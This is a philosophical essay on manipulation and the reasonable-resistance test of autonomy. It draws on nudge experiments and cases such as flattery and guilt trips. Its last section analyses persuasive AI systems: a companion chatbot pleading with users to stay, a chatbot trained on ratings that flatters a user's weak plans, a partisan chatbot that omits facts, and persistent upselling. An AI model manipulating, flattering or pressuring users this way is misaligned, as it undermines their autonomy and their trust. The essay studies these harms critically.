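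Defaults clearly affected choices about specific treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. Among people who learned about the defaults only afterwards, 46.9% of choices favoured comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2% when prolonging life was, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Among those who knew beforehand, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of about 10 points. The warning seems to have weakened the effect without eliminating it.

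Steffel, Williams and Pogacar ran seven experiments in which they disclosed what defaults were meant to do (*Ethically Deployed Defaults*, 2016). In one, they offered 429 online workers up to ten extra surveys at two cents each. The workers completed about 9.6 surveys on average when the extra ones were included by default and 7.0 when they had to add them, and disclosure made no significant difference. In another, they gave free hot chocolate to about 200 people at a university. Without disclosure, everyone had whipped cream when it came by default, and 6% had it when they had to ask for it. With disclosure, the figures were 90% and 2%.

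In a pooled analysis of four of the experiments, the default effect averaged 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without. Both effects are very large, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

Most of these choices had low stakes. *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), by Hendrik Bruns and colleagues, is an exception, because its default nudged participants to give €8 of a €10 fee. Coglode's *Transparency Effect*, a summary of what appears to be this experiment, reports that the default raised average gifts from about €1.80 to at least €2.85. The researchers told some participants about the default's influence, others about its purpose, and others about both. None of these messages significantly changed what people gave, in comparisons between disclosed and undisclosed defaults with 333, 210 and 212 participants.

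*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 effects from 23 publications and found that disclosure made people somewhat more likely to do what a nudge encouraged. However, this result disappeared in the much smaller set of data from studies that also had a group without a nudge. An earlier version of the analysis, *'Fear of the Light'?*, had found no difference across 19 studies. Defaults accounted for 88% of the effects in the later version, so it provides little evidence about other nudges.

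Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, agrees that disclosure rarely makes nudges less effective. Among studies of defaults with real consequences, he found one exception, in which the share of people who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62% to 50% when the default was disclosed. But he warns that researchers rarely confirm that disclosure makes people more aware of a nudge. In several studies, about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about the disclosure message. In another study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out.

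He also suspects that some participants comply to please the researchers. In many of these experiments, the default is to do extra unpaid work for the researchers. One disclosure message sounds more like a request than a warning, because it told participants that going along with the nudge would guarantee that the researchers could achieve their objectives.

### Why people leave a disclosed default alone

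Steffel and colleagues conclude that people lack the ability to resist defaults, not the motivation. They think a default serves as a reference point, so people first consider reasons for keeping it. They also think a warning doesn't teach people how to correct for this. In one of their experiments, 779 people imagined renting a flat with optional upgrades. Those who learned how the landlord wanted to influence them chose fewer luxury upgrades, 4.9 on average instead of 6.1, so they had evidently understood the warning and reacted to it. But they chose fewer whether or not the upgrades were the default, and the default effect did not shrink.

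In a later experiment, the researchers asked some participants, before they chose, to write down why they might prefer the standard or upgraded version of each item. This reduced the default effect from about 4.4 items to 2.4. In a follow-up study, making people wait at least a minute before choosing did not reduce the effect.

This is fairly good evidence that people find it hard to correct for a default's effect on their judgement, but much weaker evidence that they can't turn the default down. A tenant who already knew she didn't want an upgrade could have removed it in seconds. Hardly anyone asked for whipped cream when it didn't come automatically, but the obvious explanation is that most people didn't care enough to ask.

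The donation experiment also suggests that people can depart from a default that still influences them. If a group gives €2.85 on average, at most about 36% of its members can have given the default €8. Most members therefore rejected the suggested amount, even though the default probably led some of them to give more.

The results on advance directives fit this explanation too. Defaults had no detectable effect on participants' overall goals for their care, and more than three quarters of each group chose comfort. Defaults affected only choices about particular treatments, on which people probably had less settled views. However, the participants were highly educated, and an earlier study with seriously ill patients and real directives found that defaults had large effects on overall goals as well.

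Loewenstein and colleagues then had everyone fill in a second form with nothing ticked. Among those who had only just learned about the defaults, the gap fell from 17 points to 11. We would expect more of them to change their answers if the default had made many of them choose something they didn't want, but they may have kept their answers to be consistent or because they were too lazy to think again. The first form may also have changed how they thought about the treatments. In that case, the default helped create the preferences by which they later judged it, so their unchanged answers are weak evidence that they would have chosen the same way without it.

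De Marco and Douglas doubt the weaker premise partly because they treat someone who is less likely to resist as less able to. In their example, an employer enrols staff in a pension scheme by default and tells them that this is meant to increase their savings. De Marco and Douglas say that this could make opting out harder, because staff might think more carefully about the scheme and realise that it suits them, or might take the default as a recommendation. But an employee who decides that the scheme is good for her is still just as able to opt out, even though she has less reason to.

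Disclosure may be better evidence of whether people endorse an influence than of whether they can resist it. In another of Steffel and colleagues' experiments, participants rated the landlord's conduct as more ethical when he explained beforehand how the choice was set up than when he explained it after they had chosen (4.98 versus 4.42 on a seven-point scale). They were also more willing to deal with him again. Someone who knows about a nudge in advance and keeps the default has at least had a chance to object, so her not objecting is some evidence that she meets the conformity-of-wills condition, even if she had no wish to resist.

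## Whether manipulation is influence that cannot reasonably be resisted

If people are independent of any influence they could reasonably have resisted, it seems to follow that nobody can manipulate them by such means. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If A manipulates B into doing something, B is subject to A's will.
2. If B could reasonably have resisted A's influence, B is not subject to A's will.
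3. So if B could reasonably have resisted A's influence, A did not manipulate B.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise is the broad reading of the reasonable-resistance condition, which Garnett probably doesn't hold.

Defining manipulation as influence that its targets cannot reasonably resist requires both that manipulators always use such influence and that everyone who uses it is a manipulator. The conclusion implies only the first claim, and both seem to be false.

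### Manipulation that is easy to resist

A teenager asks her father for a new phone at breakfast, in the car and at bedtime. He could easily keep refusing, but eventually he buys it to get some peace. Nagging is a standard example of manipulation, although, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is hard not to notice.

This example is a problem even on the narrow reading, because nagging works partly by changing a person's options. If the father refuses, he faces another evening of complaints. That penalty is trivial, so on Garnett's account he is not subject to his daughter's will. If she has still manipulated him, the first premise is false.

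A defender of the test could deny that she manipulated him, since he may have decided that a quiet evening was worth the price of a phone. This reply is less convincing if he gives in against his better judgement because he is worn out, but then it is also less clear that he could easily have resisted.

A clumsy guilt trip is a better counterexample. The boss sighs, mentions his bad back and says he supposes he'll have to do Saturday's work alone. The worker has seen this performance many times and knows how to ignore it. This time she feels a twinge of guilt, can't be bothered to argue herself out of it, and comes in. She might say afterwards, without contradiction, that he guilt-tripped her into it and that she should have known better.

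Flattery is probably the clearest case of manipulation that can reasonably be resisted. Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* describes an employee, Carlos, who tells his boss Lucinda at a party that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He does think so, but he would have said it even if she had made a mess of it, because she has just given him a worrying performance review and he wants her to like him. Suppose this works and she goes easier on him next time. A moment's thought about the review would have exposed his motive, and nothing prevented her from thinking about it, but he still seems to have manipulated her.

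The comparison with lying supports this verdict. Someone who believes a lie that she could have checked in ten seconds has still been deceived. Much manipulation works by deceiving people, so it would be surprising if manipulation, unlike lying, required that the target could not reasonably resist it.

### Manipulation and independence

Other reasons to doubt the first premise have nothing to do with resistance. Sarah Buss, in *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005), argues that manipulators usually leave people to make their own choices, and so do not undermine their autonomy. This shows little about independence in Garnett's sense, since people who give in to a gunman also make a choice. But Buss adds that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation, because courtship, for example, often involves a good deal of it. Garnett similarly thinks that most people would rather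 be "enticed rather than reasoned into bed". On his account, people who are happy to be enticed are not subject to the other person's will. If some enticement is manipulation, they can be manipulated and still be independent.

In a more serious example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, so a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. If she would approve of what he did, she is not subject to his will. Yet it would arguably have been better for him to help her another way.

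The conclusion still fails if the first premise is restricted to manipulation that the target would object to, because Lucinda would presumably object to Carlos's flattery. The restriction itself loses little, since most people who worry about manipulation have the unwelcome kind in mind.

### Rudinow on pressure and weakness

Joel Rudinow's *Manipulation* (1978), one of the earliest philosophical papers on the subject, gives the definition of manipulation closest to the reasonable-resistance test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rudinow first says that manipulators use deception or pressure, or play on a supposed weakness. He then counts pressure as manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, so his final definition mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness.

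This helps explain why some pressure isn't manipulative. A shop that announces a price rise for next week pressures all its customers to buy now. But a salesman plays on a customer's weakness if he keeps reminding her of the deadline because he knows she panics at the thought of missing a bargain.

In another of Gorin's examples, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding his aim. After a stressful event she relapses, her work suffers, and he gets the job. He hasn't deceived her about anything, but he has manipulated her by exploiting a compulsion, and that compulsion is also why it would be harsh to expect her to resist. Rudinow's definition and the test give the same result in her case, for nearly the same reason.

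Rudinow's definition and the test disagree about other people. Rudinow doesn't require deception to be hard to see through, so his definition can cover Carlos, who misleads Lucinda about why he is praising her. Rudinow also defines *attempting* to manipulate someone, which depends on the weakness the manipulator thinks the target has. A teenager who believes that her father always gives in after three days is attempting to manipulate him, even if he could last a month. The test depends only on his actual ability to resist, which is irrelevant under Rudinow's definition.

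Other accounts of manipulation as pressure are harder to reconcile with the test. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he doesn't. They say he would find it awkward and difficult to resist, but not overwhelmingly so, and they count this as manipulation. Kligman and Culver distinguish manipulation from coercion on the grounds that manipulation can reasonably be resisted.

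### Influence that is hard to resist but not manipulative

A mathematician who follows a sound proof line by line may be unable to doubt the theorem, just as a detective who sees a clear recording of the crime may be unable to keep believing his suspect is innocent. Neither could reasonably be expected to resist being convinced, but it would be absurd to say that whoever showed them the proof or the recording had manipulated them.

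Emotional influence can be like this too. Suppose a father asks a stranger to donate bone marrow to his daughter, who will die without it. Everything he tells the stranger is true, and she feels no more pity than the situation calls for. She finds she can't say no. He has moved her powerfully, but he did so by helping her see how much is at stake.

Garnett thinks it very plausible that a person's action isn't unfree merely because self-interest, morality and immediate inclination all favour it so strongly that she is almost certain to do it. Otherwise, he argues, reason itself could undermine freedom. If he is right, someone doesn't control us merely by showing us a decisive reason.

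A defender of the test could propose that people can resist an influence, in the sense that matters, if they would have rejected it given good enough reason. The mathematician would have rejected the proof if it had contained an obvious mistake, and the donor would have refused if the father's story had been full of inconsistencies. The alcoholic's craving, by contrast, might have overcome her however strong her reasons for staying sober.

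This proposal gives better results for the proof and the plea. But it makes manipulation depend on how well an influence responds to reasons rather than how hard it is to resist. That brings it close to Gorin's view that manipulation is a process of influence that fails to track reasons.

### Manipulating people with accurate reasons

A person can manipulate someone while giving her accurate reasons, though people usually contrast the two. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as evidence against her position, because she thinks he would be wrong to take them that way. Everything she tells him is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

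Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it usually wrongs Bob. Bob presumably wants to decide using all the evidence he would find relevant, and he hasn't agreed to let Anna choose it for him. She also gains by not telling him what she is doing, because she is more persuasive if she seems to be giving him the whole case.

Leaving something out isn't always rational manipulation. Anna might have time only for what she considers her best arguments. For an omission to count as rational manipulation, Breakey also requires that Bob have no compelling reason to expect Anna to suppress this sort of evidence. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesman will dwell on his product's good points. They can allow for this or look elsewhere.

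The test could give either verdict on Bob. If he had a phone, he could have looked up the facts in a minute, which suggests that he could easily have resisted. But he had no reason to think he needed to. If "could reasonably be expected to resist" means that he ought to have been on his guard, then nobody could expect it of Bob, though they could expect it of someone dealing with a salesman. This version of the test fits Breakey's cases better, but it depends much more on what people are entitled to assume about each other than on how hard it would be to resist.

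Gorin goes further and claims that people can manipulate others with sound arguments that leave nothing out. In his example, James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques is convinced that life would not be worth living if there were no God. James gives him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, hoping that Jacques will kill himself, and Jacques does. Gorin thinks that James manipulates Jacques but leaves his autonomy intact.

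On Garnett's account, Jacques is subject to James's will because he would surely have repudiated James's intention if he had known about it. But an honest friend could have given Jacques the same arguments, and they would have been just as hard to resist. If James manipulated Jacques and the friend would not have, the difference can't be how hard the arguments were to resist.

One could instead say that James used rational persuasion wickedly, without calling it manipulation. In *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) hold that A rationally persuades B if A intentionally changes B's attitude only by giving B reasons, and B changes it because he recognises those reasons. They argue that such persuasion can still be wrong if it shares the features that make other kinds of influence wrong, such as treating someone as less than an equal. This would let us criticise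 James, and perhaps Anna, without settling whether either is a manipulator.

### What a defender of the test could say

One reply to the counterexamples is that a person can manipulate someone without controlling her. The boss's sighing was manipulative because of what he was trying to do and how. But the worker could easily have ignored it, so she decided independently to come in. This seems a sensible way to describe many half-hearted or clumsy attempts.

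However, it gives up the first premise if the boss did manipulate her. The defender could insist that Carlos only tried to manipulate Lucinda, but it would be strange to say this when the attempt got him what he wanted. It is more natural to say that he manipulated her without controlling her, in which case we can't use the test to determine who has been manipulated.

A more modest reply is that the test was meant to determine only whether people are subject to another's will, not whether anyone has wronged them. One could separate these questions for manipulation, as Garnett does for coercion. Carlos might then wrong Lucinda even though she keeps her independence. This is consistent, but people who ask whether something was manipulation often want to know whether they have a complaint, and they could no longer use the test to find out.

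A defender could also add the conformity-of-wills condition, under which people remain independent of influences they would endorse. This handles the proof and the bone marrow donor, because most people are glad to learn the truth and to hear from someone who urgently needs their help. But it doesn't help with manipulation that is easy to resist. The worker and Lucinda already count as independent under the reasonable-resistance test, and adding a second way to remain independent can't make them count as controlled.

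To get a different verdict on Lucinda, we would have to judge influence on preferences by endorsement alone, as Garnett does on the narrow reading. Lucinda would object to the flattery, so she is subject to Carlos's will, though perhaps only slightly. This is probably the best account of her independence, but resistibility then plays no part in the verdict. The account also doesn't make endorsement a definition of manipulation, because the parent who doesn't want to hear the evidence about her missing child is subject to the will of the person who convinces her, even if he doesn't manipulate her.

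### How rival accounts judge the same cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts of manipulation that don't depend on whether the target could resist. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) treats it as trickery that induces faulty states of mind. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle extends this account to pressure. He argues that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, so both trickery and pressure induce mistakes.

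For Michael Klenk (2022), a manipulator is careless in that he influences people without regard to whether his method reveals reasons for them to do what he wants. In Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), a manipulator must intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Gorin's view is similar, but it doesn't require the manipulator to lead anyone away from what she has reason to do.

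The table applies these definitions to the cases above, assuming each influence succeeds. The first column of verdicts uses the test as a full definition of manipulation.

| Case | Cannot reasonably be resisted | Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Induced mistake (Noggle 2025) | Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | Failure to track reasons, or interference with them (Gorin; Renzo) |
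|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager's nagging | No | No | Yes, if the father acts against his better judgement | Yes | Probably |
| Clumsy guilt trip | No | No | Yes, if her guilt is excessive or she acts against her better judgement | Yes | Yes |
| Carlos's flattery | No | No, since Lucinda could easily have seen through it | Yes, if she thinks better of him than she should | Yes | Yes |
| Drinks offered to the alcoholic | Yes, if holding out was too much to ask | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
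| Sound proof, honestly offered | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Father's truthful plea | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Anna's omission | Depends on whether Bob should have been on his guard | Probably | Unclear | Probably not | Unclear |

Like the reasonable-resistance test, the hidden-influence account handles flattery badly, because it also exempts influences that the target could easily have noticed. It handles the case of the alcoholic worse than the test does, because the alcoholic's rival hides nothing and so doesn't count as a manipulator.

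Klenk's account fits most of the cases, but it may be too broad. It seems to cover the candidate who wears a suit to an interview, since he probably doesn't care whether the suit reveals any reason to hire him. Noggle's account depends on whether people act against their better judgement when they give in to pressure. A father who calmly decides to give in for the sake of a quiet evening doesn't, so on this account his daughter hasn't manipulated him. That verdict is defensible, but not everyone will share it.

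Accounts based on responding to reasons have to specify whether they mean the reasons there actually are or the reasons as the influenced person sees them. Anna thinks that the facts she leaves out are no reason for Bob to change his mind. She is hindering him from responding to the reasons as he sees them, but if she is right, she may be helping him respond to the reasons there actually are.

Despite these problems, the accounts of Noggle, Klenk, Gorin and Renzo handle the ordinary cases better than the test does. They classify influence by how it works and what the influencer is doing, so they can distinguish a sound proof from a guilt trip regardless of which is easier to resist.

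Resistibility might still have a smaller role. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict definition, and that influences resemble the clearest cases to varying degrees. One feature he lists is exploiting someone's psychological vulnerabilities. If he is right, a case of manipulation might be clearer or more serious when the person could hardly have resisted, even though manipulation doesn't require this.

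### Whether the test puts the burden on the target

Some people will object that the test focuses on the wrong person. Carlos set out to use Lucinda, but the result depends on whether she could reasonably have resisted him. If she could have, the test implies that he didn't control her, which sounds like telling her that it was her own fault. The test might even encourage people to flatter and nag, as long as they use methods a sensible person could resist.

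The test measures Lucinda's independence and doesn't excuse Carlos. Garnett calls social autonomy a "eudaimonic and not a deontic notion", meaning that it describes part of a good life and doesn't directly settle people's rights or who has wronged whom. Someone who leaves her bicycle unlocked makes it easier to steal, but the thief is no less to blame. Similarly, Carlos can be fully to blame for trying to use Lucinda even if she could easily have stopped him.

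This answers the charge that the test excuses manipulators, but it deals less well with the effort that resisting takes. Each attempt at flattery may be easy to see through, but a manager who has to examine every compliment for a hidden motive is burdened even if nobody ever succeeds in controlling her. A test applied to one influence at a time will miss this burden. Garnett could reply that such vigilance makes the manager's life worse in other ways, such as by making it harder for her to trust people.

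The burden is also heavier for some people than others. Someone desperate for money or afraid of losing her friends may find it much harder to resist pressure. The complaint therefore has more force against an impersonal standard of reasonableness, which ignores these differences, than against a personal one, which takes them into account.

The opposite risk is seeing people as victims too readily. Sarah Skwire, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, criticises the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller for inferring manipulation by marketers from consumer purchases they consider irrational. She thinks this shows contempt for the choices of people poorer than Akerlof and Shiller. The reasonable-resistance condition at least requires evidence about what people could have done, so an unwise purchase isn't enough to prove that somebody else was in control.

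## Applying the test to persuasive AI systems

A persuasive system is an AI system whose outputs change what people believe, want or do. When Carlos flatters Lucinda, the will she might be subject to is obviously his. If a chatbot flatters her into buying something, she might be subject to the will of the company that runs it, of a customer who gave it instructions, or perhaps of the chatbot itself, or she might not be subject to anyone's will. Since flattery works on her preferences, she is subject to someone's will on Garnett's definition only if they intended to get her to buy. So we have to ask who, if anyone, was trying to influence her before we ask whether she could have resisted.

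### The customer, the company and the system

The simplest option is that the customer intends the influence. A campaign manager who instructs a chatbot to win votes for her candidate intends to get people to vote for him, even though she doesn't know what it will write to each voter. Similarly, if the boss tells his deputy to get the worker in on Saturday and doesn't care how, and the deputy makes the worker feel guilty enough to come, she has still come in because the boss set out to make her.

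Companies are a harder case because it is unclear whether they intend to manipulate anyone. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, imagines Alice, who scrolls through photos of her friends at parties on a site called Sharely, grows dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, and then sees an advert and buys concert tickets. An algorithm arranged the photos and the advert in that order because similar users tend to click on adverts after seeing such photos. Graff doubts that we can find an intention to manipulate Alice anywhere in the company. Philosophers dispute whether companies have intentions at all, and most of those who believe in group intentions trace them back to individuals. But perhaps nobody in the company foresaw what the algorithm would do to her.

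This is a good reason not to accuse the company of *intending to manipulate* Alice. But subjection, as defined, requires only an intention to get her to do something, such as click on adverts, and a company that trains an algorithm to maximise clicks surely intends people to click. Even if companies can't have intentions, the managers who chose that target can. Garnett also accepts that a person can be subject to a government's will, in the example of the drunk driver deterred by a new law.

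But what the company wanted limits what it controls. Sharely's owner wanted Alice to click, and the ticket seller wanted her to buy a ticket. Neither cared whether she gave up her plan to study French in the evenings. If she would object to their methods, she may be subject to their wills when she clicks and buys, but she is not subject to anyone's will when she neglects her French, which may be what she minds most.

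Whether the system itself has a will depends partly on what we mean by intention. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about the system's mind or moral status. They discuss testing whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose a companion chatbot pleads with users who try to log off. Its developers could set up a test in which pleading fails and jokes work. If the chatbot switched to jokes, that would be some evidence that it was planning to keep people talking rather than just repeating phrases from its training data.

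*Against Coercion* (2026) says that current language models, the systems behind chatbots, are arguably somewhat responsive to reasons, but that a model can produce a deep rational analysis while remaining "entirely passive in execution". So responding to reasons doesn't seem to be enough for having a will. A chatbot might follow an argument about whether a user should log off without wanting her to log off or to stay.

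Planning is better evidence of a will, but it is unclear whether a system that plans without experiencing or caring about anything has the kind of will that Garnett thinks it is bad to be subject to. We can often leave this question open, because a company or customer wanted what the system brought about. The question matters most when a system steers people towards something that no person wanted.

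### Influence that nobody intended

Carroll and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Developers train a system by adjusting it to raise some score, and manipulating people may raise that score. A recommender system, which chooses what to show people, might learn to start them on long video series if developers reward it for viewing time, because people dislike abandoning something they have put hours into. A chatbot that learns from people's ratings of its answers might come to sound authoritative when it is wrong, if this fools the raters. A language model might also imitate the manipulative characters in the novels it learned from.

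Carroll and colleagues presented most of this as possible rather than established. Part of their evidence was that platforms had deliberately demoted angry posts and clickbait. This is consistent with recommenders having learned to exploit such posts, but Carroll and colleagues granted that the posts may also have spread for other reasons, such as supply and demand.

A company can intend a result without intending the method that produces it. If it rewards its recommender for viewing time, it wants people to keep watching, even if nobody there thought of exploiting their reluctance to abandon a series. The company is like the boss who doesn't care how his deputy gets the worker in. Viewers can be subject to the company's will if they would object to it keeping them watching by any means that works.

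Suppose a chatbot trained on user ratings learns to praise people because they rate praise highly. It praises a user's weak business plan, and she resigns from her job to pursue it. The company wanted high ratings, but nobody wanted her to resign. Unless the chatbot has a will, she is not subject to anyone's will in resigning, and her situation is more like that of the worker whose firm was flooded. She may still have a serious complaint. Graff compares companies that put users' autonomy at risk to a housing company that is at fault, whatever it intended, when a building it neglected collapses on its tenants.

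*The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), edited by Jongepier and Klenk, includes two other responses to this problem. In one, Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues treat manipulation by engagement-maximising systems as an emergent phenomenon that we can't trace to any individual's intentions. This is plausible for the systems' methods but less so for the engagement they produce, since somebody usually wanted it.

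Jessica Pepp and colleagues do not require a manipulator to have a particular state of mind. As Graff reports their proposal, a feature of a machine manipulates people only if the machine has it partly because it tends to influence them in that way. An AI companion's pleading meets this condition if training reinforced whatever kept users talking, but not if the companion pleads only because characters in novels do. This distinction is sensible, although Graff points out that it is often impossible to explain why a complex system produced a particular output. The condition is meant to be necessary but not sufficient, so a baby's crying can presumably meet it without being manipulative.

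### Definitions that keep or drop intent

Definitions of AI manipulation differ on whether it requires intention. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulative outputs by their likely effects. Such outputs are likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on that work but describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) counts a system as manipulative if someone designed it to bypass people's reasoning.

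Carroll and colleagues see problems whether or not a definition of manipulation requires intent. Requiring intent means measuring it, and nobody agrees how. But without that requirement, we may count accidents as manipulation. While learning, a system may try actions more or less at random, and one could be covert and harmful and also earn a high score. It seems odd to call this manipulation if the system never does it again.

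In *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, Cheong (2024) defines AI manipulation as subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. She does not require intent, because biased data, design choices and unpredictable outputs can together steer people even if no single person meant them to. She lists six elements: the user changes in some way; the change comes mainly from interacting with the AI; the user is not fully aware of the influence; the influence works through subtle mechanisms; it may build up gradually; and it operates on a scale no human manipulator could match.

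Cheong is right that unintended influence can matter as much to the user as deliberate influence. But her definition seems too broad, because it would cover an AI maths tutor that picks each exercise based on a pupil's earlier mistakes. The tutor changes what the pupil believes, it personalises content (one of her subtle mechanisms), its effects build up, and it can teach a million pupils at once. Few pupils are fully aware of how it works, but it would be strange to call teaching them algebra this way manipulation.

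Definitions like hers are useful for deciding which systems to investigate, because investigators can look for harmful effects before working out who wanted them. They are less useful for deciding whether anyone controls the user, which requires knowing whose aim the user is serving.

### Four cases

A woman who wants to stop smoking pays for a coaching app. It messages her at the times she usually smokes and reminds her of what she has told it about her daughter's asthma. She asked for this, so she meets the conformity-of-wills condition, like the man who hired the hypnotist. She is independent on both readings, even if the messages are very hard to ignore. But her consent may not cover every method. El-Sayed and colleagues mention fitness coaches who give clients sound evidence about exercise and also shame them about their bodies, and a client could want the evidence without the shaming.

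Suppose that at ten one night she craves a cigarette, resents the app, reads its message and doesn't smoke. As with Jane and her car keys, Garnett goes by what she accepts at the time. On the narrow reading, she is briefly subject to the will of a company she is paying to help her. On the broad reading, she is still independent if she could easily have put her phone in a drawer. The broad reading handles this case better, although one could also give her original request more weight than her feelings at ten o'clock.

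A customer asks an online shop's assistant for a good kettle. The assistant puts the shop's own brand first and doesn't mention a cheaper rival that the shop also sells. The shop intends her to buy its own brand. On the narrow reading, she is subject to the shop's will if she would object to its methods, though only slightly if she might well have bought that kettle anyway. On the broad reading, it matters whether she could reasonably be expected to compare prices. She probably could, because most people expect a shop to promote its own products. If the assistant had claimed to be impartial, she would have had much less reason to check.

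If the assistant were her only way of shopping, leaving out the rival kettle would effectively remove an option. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine might exert coercive power in this way over someone who relies on it. On both readings, the question would then be whether she could reasonably be expected to do without that kettle, and she could. The answer might differ if she were looking for a medicine or a job.

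**A political chatbot.** A voter asks a chatbot about an election, and it gives her thirty facts, all true and all favourable to one candidate. This is Anna's omission on a larger scale. It is harder to resist than it looks, because the voter can check each fact in a minute but that won't reveal the facts she needs, which the chatbot left out. Her best protection is knowing that the chatbot works for the candidate's campaign.

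If she knows this and doesn't mind, she is independent on both readings. If she thinks the chatbot is a neutral source and would resent the selection, she is subject to the campaign's will on the narrow reading, and probably on the broad one too, since she had no reason to look elsewhere. A voter who knows it is a campaign chatbot and objects to campaigns lobbying her at all, but reads on and changes her vote, is independent only on the broad reading.

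A user tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed. It says that it will be lonely without her and begs her to stay, so she stays for another half hour. The chatbot's owner makes it do this because the owner wants people to spend more time on the app. Some users may enjoy having a companion that misses them, and if they accept the owner's reasons, they are independent. On the narrow reading, a user who would object is subject to the owner's will. On the broad reading, whether she is subject to it depends on how hard it was for her to log off. Logging off may be trivial for someone with a partner asleep next door but very hard for someone who talks to nobody else.

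Carroll and colleagues suggest that people who know about an influence but don't assent to it are being coerced, not manipulated. That seems wrong for a user who sees exactly what her AI companion is doing and resents it, but stays because she would feel mean leaving. Nothing bad would have happened to her if she had logged off, so she doesn't seem to have been coerced.

The table assumes that the influence worked and that the shop, campaign or app owner wanted it to.

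| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | Independent, except perhaps when a craving makes her reject its help | Independent, even during a craving if she could easily ignore it |
| Shopping assistant | Slightly subject to the shop's will if she would object | Independent if she could be expected to compare prices |
| Political chatbot | Subject to the campaign's will if she would object to the selection or the lobbying | Independent if she knew whose chatbot it was and could easily look elsewhere |
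| Companion | Subject to the owner's will if she would object to the pleading | Independent if she could log off without much difficulty |

The narrow reading requires us to know what users would object to. Carroll and colleagues propose asking them, for example, how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month and whether they approve of how it has changed them. The first question is probably the better guide to whether they endorse the influence, since the influence itself could have produced their later approval.

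### A hundred easy refusals

The broad reading requires us to know how hard each user would find it to resist, which is difficult to judge with persuasive systems. A billboard is the same for everyone, so we can ask how easily an ordinary person could resist it. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a generative system can adjust its strategy to each reply in real time and influence people in steps too small to notice. If it keeps trying until it finds what works on a particular user, knowing that the average user would have resisted is not very reassuring.

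A persuasive AI system that could detect when people are stressed or anxious could also send its messages at those times. Saghai lists both states among the things that make influence harder to resist. Graff distinguishes inducing a passing state of mind, such as insecurity, from exploiting one that is already there. He cites a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, which claimed that the company could tell when teenagers felt "anxious" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target adverts.

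Persistence is a separate problem. Suppose a companion app offers a user a lifetime subscription every evening, and each offer independently has a 2% chance of success. She is very likely to refuse on any given evening, but the chance that she refuses 100 offers in a row is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. This leaves about an 87% chance that she gives in at least once. The chance that she has given in passes 50% at the 35th offer.

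The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If 2% of users accept the first offer and the other 98% would never accept any, then 100 offers achieve no more than one. If a user gets better at refusing, so that her chance of giving in starts at 2% and halves with each offer, her chance of ever giving in never rises above about 4%. But tiredness or a system that learns from each refusal could make later offers more effective than the first.

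Even if the 87% figure is right, it doesn't show that anyone controls her. Someone who takes a biscuit 2% of the times she passes the tin will probably have taken at least one after 100 passes, even though she could have refused every time.

The total matters more when a single success is enough for the influencer. If the companion's owner only wants another half hour of her time, 100 attempts by the companion lead to two late nights on average, which hardly looks like control. But if the owner wants to sell her a lifetime subscription, she has to refuse every time to avoid buying one.

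This bears on whether we should judge resistibility for each attempt or for the whole relationship. By Garnett's measure, each offer raises the probability that she buys by only about two percentage points, while the series raises it from perhaps nothing to 87%. If the owner planned to keep asking until she bought, it seems right to judge the series, because that is how he intended to get her to buy. Judging the whole relationship would be too broad, since she may be subject to his will when she buys the subscription but not when she takes the companion's advice about her garden.

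She could resist a series of offers by ending it, so she doesn't have to be able to refuse 100 times. If she knows that one tap in the settings would end the offers and never bothers, we can reasonably expect her to resist, much as we can expect it of the father who buys the phone for a quiet evening. If the only way to end them is to delete a companion she relies on, that may be too much to ask.

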